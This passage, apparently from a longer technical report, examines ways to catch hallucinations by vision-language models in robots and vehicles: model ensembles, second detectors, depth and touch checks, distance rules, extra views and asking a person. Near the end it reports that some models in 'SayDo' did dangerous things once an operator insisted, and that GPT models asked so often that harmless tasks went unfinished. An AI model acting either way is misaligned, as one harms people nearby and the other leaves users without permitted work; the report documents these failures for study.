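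When all the descriptions came from one model, the selected one was free of false details in 73% to 81% of scenes, only 1 to 7 percentage points better than with no selection. With three different models, the figure was 87%. When the models instead read and revised each other's descriptions in a debate, the figure was 79% to 82%. The selection method took 0.84 seconds per scene, in which time a car at 50 km/h covers about 12 metres, and the debates took 1.7 to 2.6 seconds.

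Mixing models helps because their errors differ. Suppose each of three models reports an absent pedestrian at 10% of empty crossings. If the errors are independent, at least two models make the same false report at 2.8% of those crossings. If all three learned to associate crossings with pedestrians and err on the same images, they all make the false report at 10% of the crossings, and their agreement is no more reliable than one model's report. Long and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot correct a hallucination that all the models share.

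It could even make things worse. If two models hallucinate a pedestrian and the third correctly omits it, the correct description is the unusual one. The same is true when only one model detects a real child between parked cars. The selection score would not reveal this second, more dangerous failure because it counts false details but not omissions.

### A second detector

A robot can use a separate object detector to check a VLM's report of an object before reaching for it. Suppose the VLM finds 95% of real kettles and falsely reports one in 10% of kitchens without one, while the detector's figures are 90% and 5%. If their errors are independent and the robot requires both to agree, the false-report rate falls from 10% to 0.5%, but the robot finds only 85.5% of real kettles. If the detector repeats half of the VLM's false reports, the rate falls only to 5%.

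A detector gives a location in the image for each object it reports, so the software can check that location. But the detector was also trained on photographs in which kettles stand near stoves, so it may report a kettle partly because a stove is in view. Running it on a crop of the region in question would remove much of that context, but also clues that help it detect small objects.

In the policy tests by Wu and colleagues, OpenVLA succeeded slightly more often when a detector marked the target (25.3%) than when people marked it with a box (22.9%) or points (24.4%), so the detector was good enough for objects that were present. But a detector with a veto can also reject a real object and stop the robot, as happened when the Toyota robot stalled because its detector missed a bottle. Detectors are most likely to miss small, partly hidden and unusual objects. A veto is better suited to objects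 the robot needs to use than to hazards, because missing a hazard would cancel a real warning.

### Depth and touch

A depth camera can show whether anything rises from the worktop where the VLM reports a kettle. It could also have shown that the mug shown on the monitor in *SayDo* was flat. The check is quick once the camera is running, and it does not depend on what kitchens usually contain. But it would not distinguish a kettle from a toaster, and it may wrongly reject a knife lying flat or a glass object, because many depth sensors measure glass badly.

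The check should use the measured shape directly, because models trained on depth data, like those that described scanned rooms, can also hallucinate objects.

Touch is the most direct test of a grasp. If the gripper's fingers close completely, they are probably holding nothing, even if the camera image seems to show an object. Checking the gap between the fingers takes a fraction of a second and should stop many of the attempts in which a policy like OpenVLA continues the task without the object. The check might miss a sheet of paper or a thin cloth, however, and it comes too late to prevent the arm from reaching into an empty or dangerous place.

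### A rule for distance

For the worker and the excavator, another detector would only confirm that both are there. The useful evidence is their distance on the ground. Suppose the machine can reach 9 metres, a worker walks at 1.5 metres per second, the system needs 2 seconds to respond and the measurement can be wrong by 1 metre. A cautious rule would warn at any distance below:

9 + (1.5 × 2) + 1 = 13 metres

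A worker at 12 metres triggers a warning, although the bucket cannot reach that far, but a worker at 20 metres does not, however strongly the scene suggests an accident. The calculation takes almost no time, but the rule needs positions from a depth sensor, a laser scanner or tags that the workers wear. It misses any worker it cannot locate and any danger that does not depend on this distance, such as a collapsing trench.

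A direct measurement also avoids the weakness of Zhou's distance probe, which failed on real photographs.

### Moving the camera

A robot with a poor view of the corner can move closer or look from another angle. The software must then combine the views without counting the prior each time. If the model's prior odds are 7 to 3 and it reports odds of 7 to 6 after a view, dividing the second by the first gives the evidence from the image:

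(7/6) ÷ (7/3) = 1/2

Three independent views of this kind give odds of 7/3 × (1/2)³, or 7 to 24, a probability of 23%.

The division requires an estimate of the model's prior. Engineers could estimate it by asking the model about a picture with the corner blanked out, but this has the same weakness as VCD, since the model may answer "no" because something is blank. The views also have to differ, since ten frames from one spot repeat the same shadow.

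At half a metre per second, a robot takes 2 seconds to move a metre, plus the time for the new query. A rule that requires sightings from several angles will also reject real objects visible from only one, such as a kettle behind a cupboard door.

### Asking a person

To stop and ask at the right moments, a robot needs a measure of doubt that separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Mammen and colleagues tested a score that combines the uncertainty of an answer with how much the relevant parts of the image contributed to it. On questions based on French driving theory tests with clear images, the score's AUROC was close to chance, ranging from 0.49 to 0.57 across the five models. On the nuScenes questions it ranged from 0.52 to 0.67, and glare lowered the highest of these to 0.60.

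If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, asking about the most doubtful fifth of Qwen3.5-9B's answers would catch about 22% of its errors on the theory questions and 27% on nuScenes, compared with 20% for a fifth chosen at random.

Disagreement between different checks may be a better signal. Take the VLM and detector from the earlier example and show them 1,000 kitchens with a kettle and 1,000 without:

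| | Kettle present | No kettle |
|---|---|---|
| VLM reports a kettle | 950 | 100 |
| Detector agrees | 855 | 5 |
| Detector disagrees | 95 | 95 |

A veto would reject the 95 real kettles in the last row along with the 95 false ones. A robot that asks in those 190 cases could keep the real ones, but it would have to ask in about one kitchen in ten. It would still reach for the 5 false kettles that both systems report.

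The robot's question to a person should be neutral, such as "Is there a dishwasher here?", because "Which side is the dishwasher on?" presupposes that there is one. The question should also name the object in doubt, as the more effective messages in HEAL's feedback test did. The person may know what is behind a cupboard door, but may also be thinking of another kitchen, so an instruction to carry on is weaker evidence that the object is there than new information about its location. Some models in *SayDo* did dangerous things after the operator merely insisted.

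A reply can take seconds or minutes. That may be acceptable before a robot fetches a kettle, but not when a car may need to brake. Frequent questions can also leave harmless tasks unfinished, as they did for the GPT models in *SayDo*.
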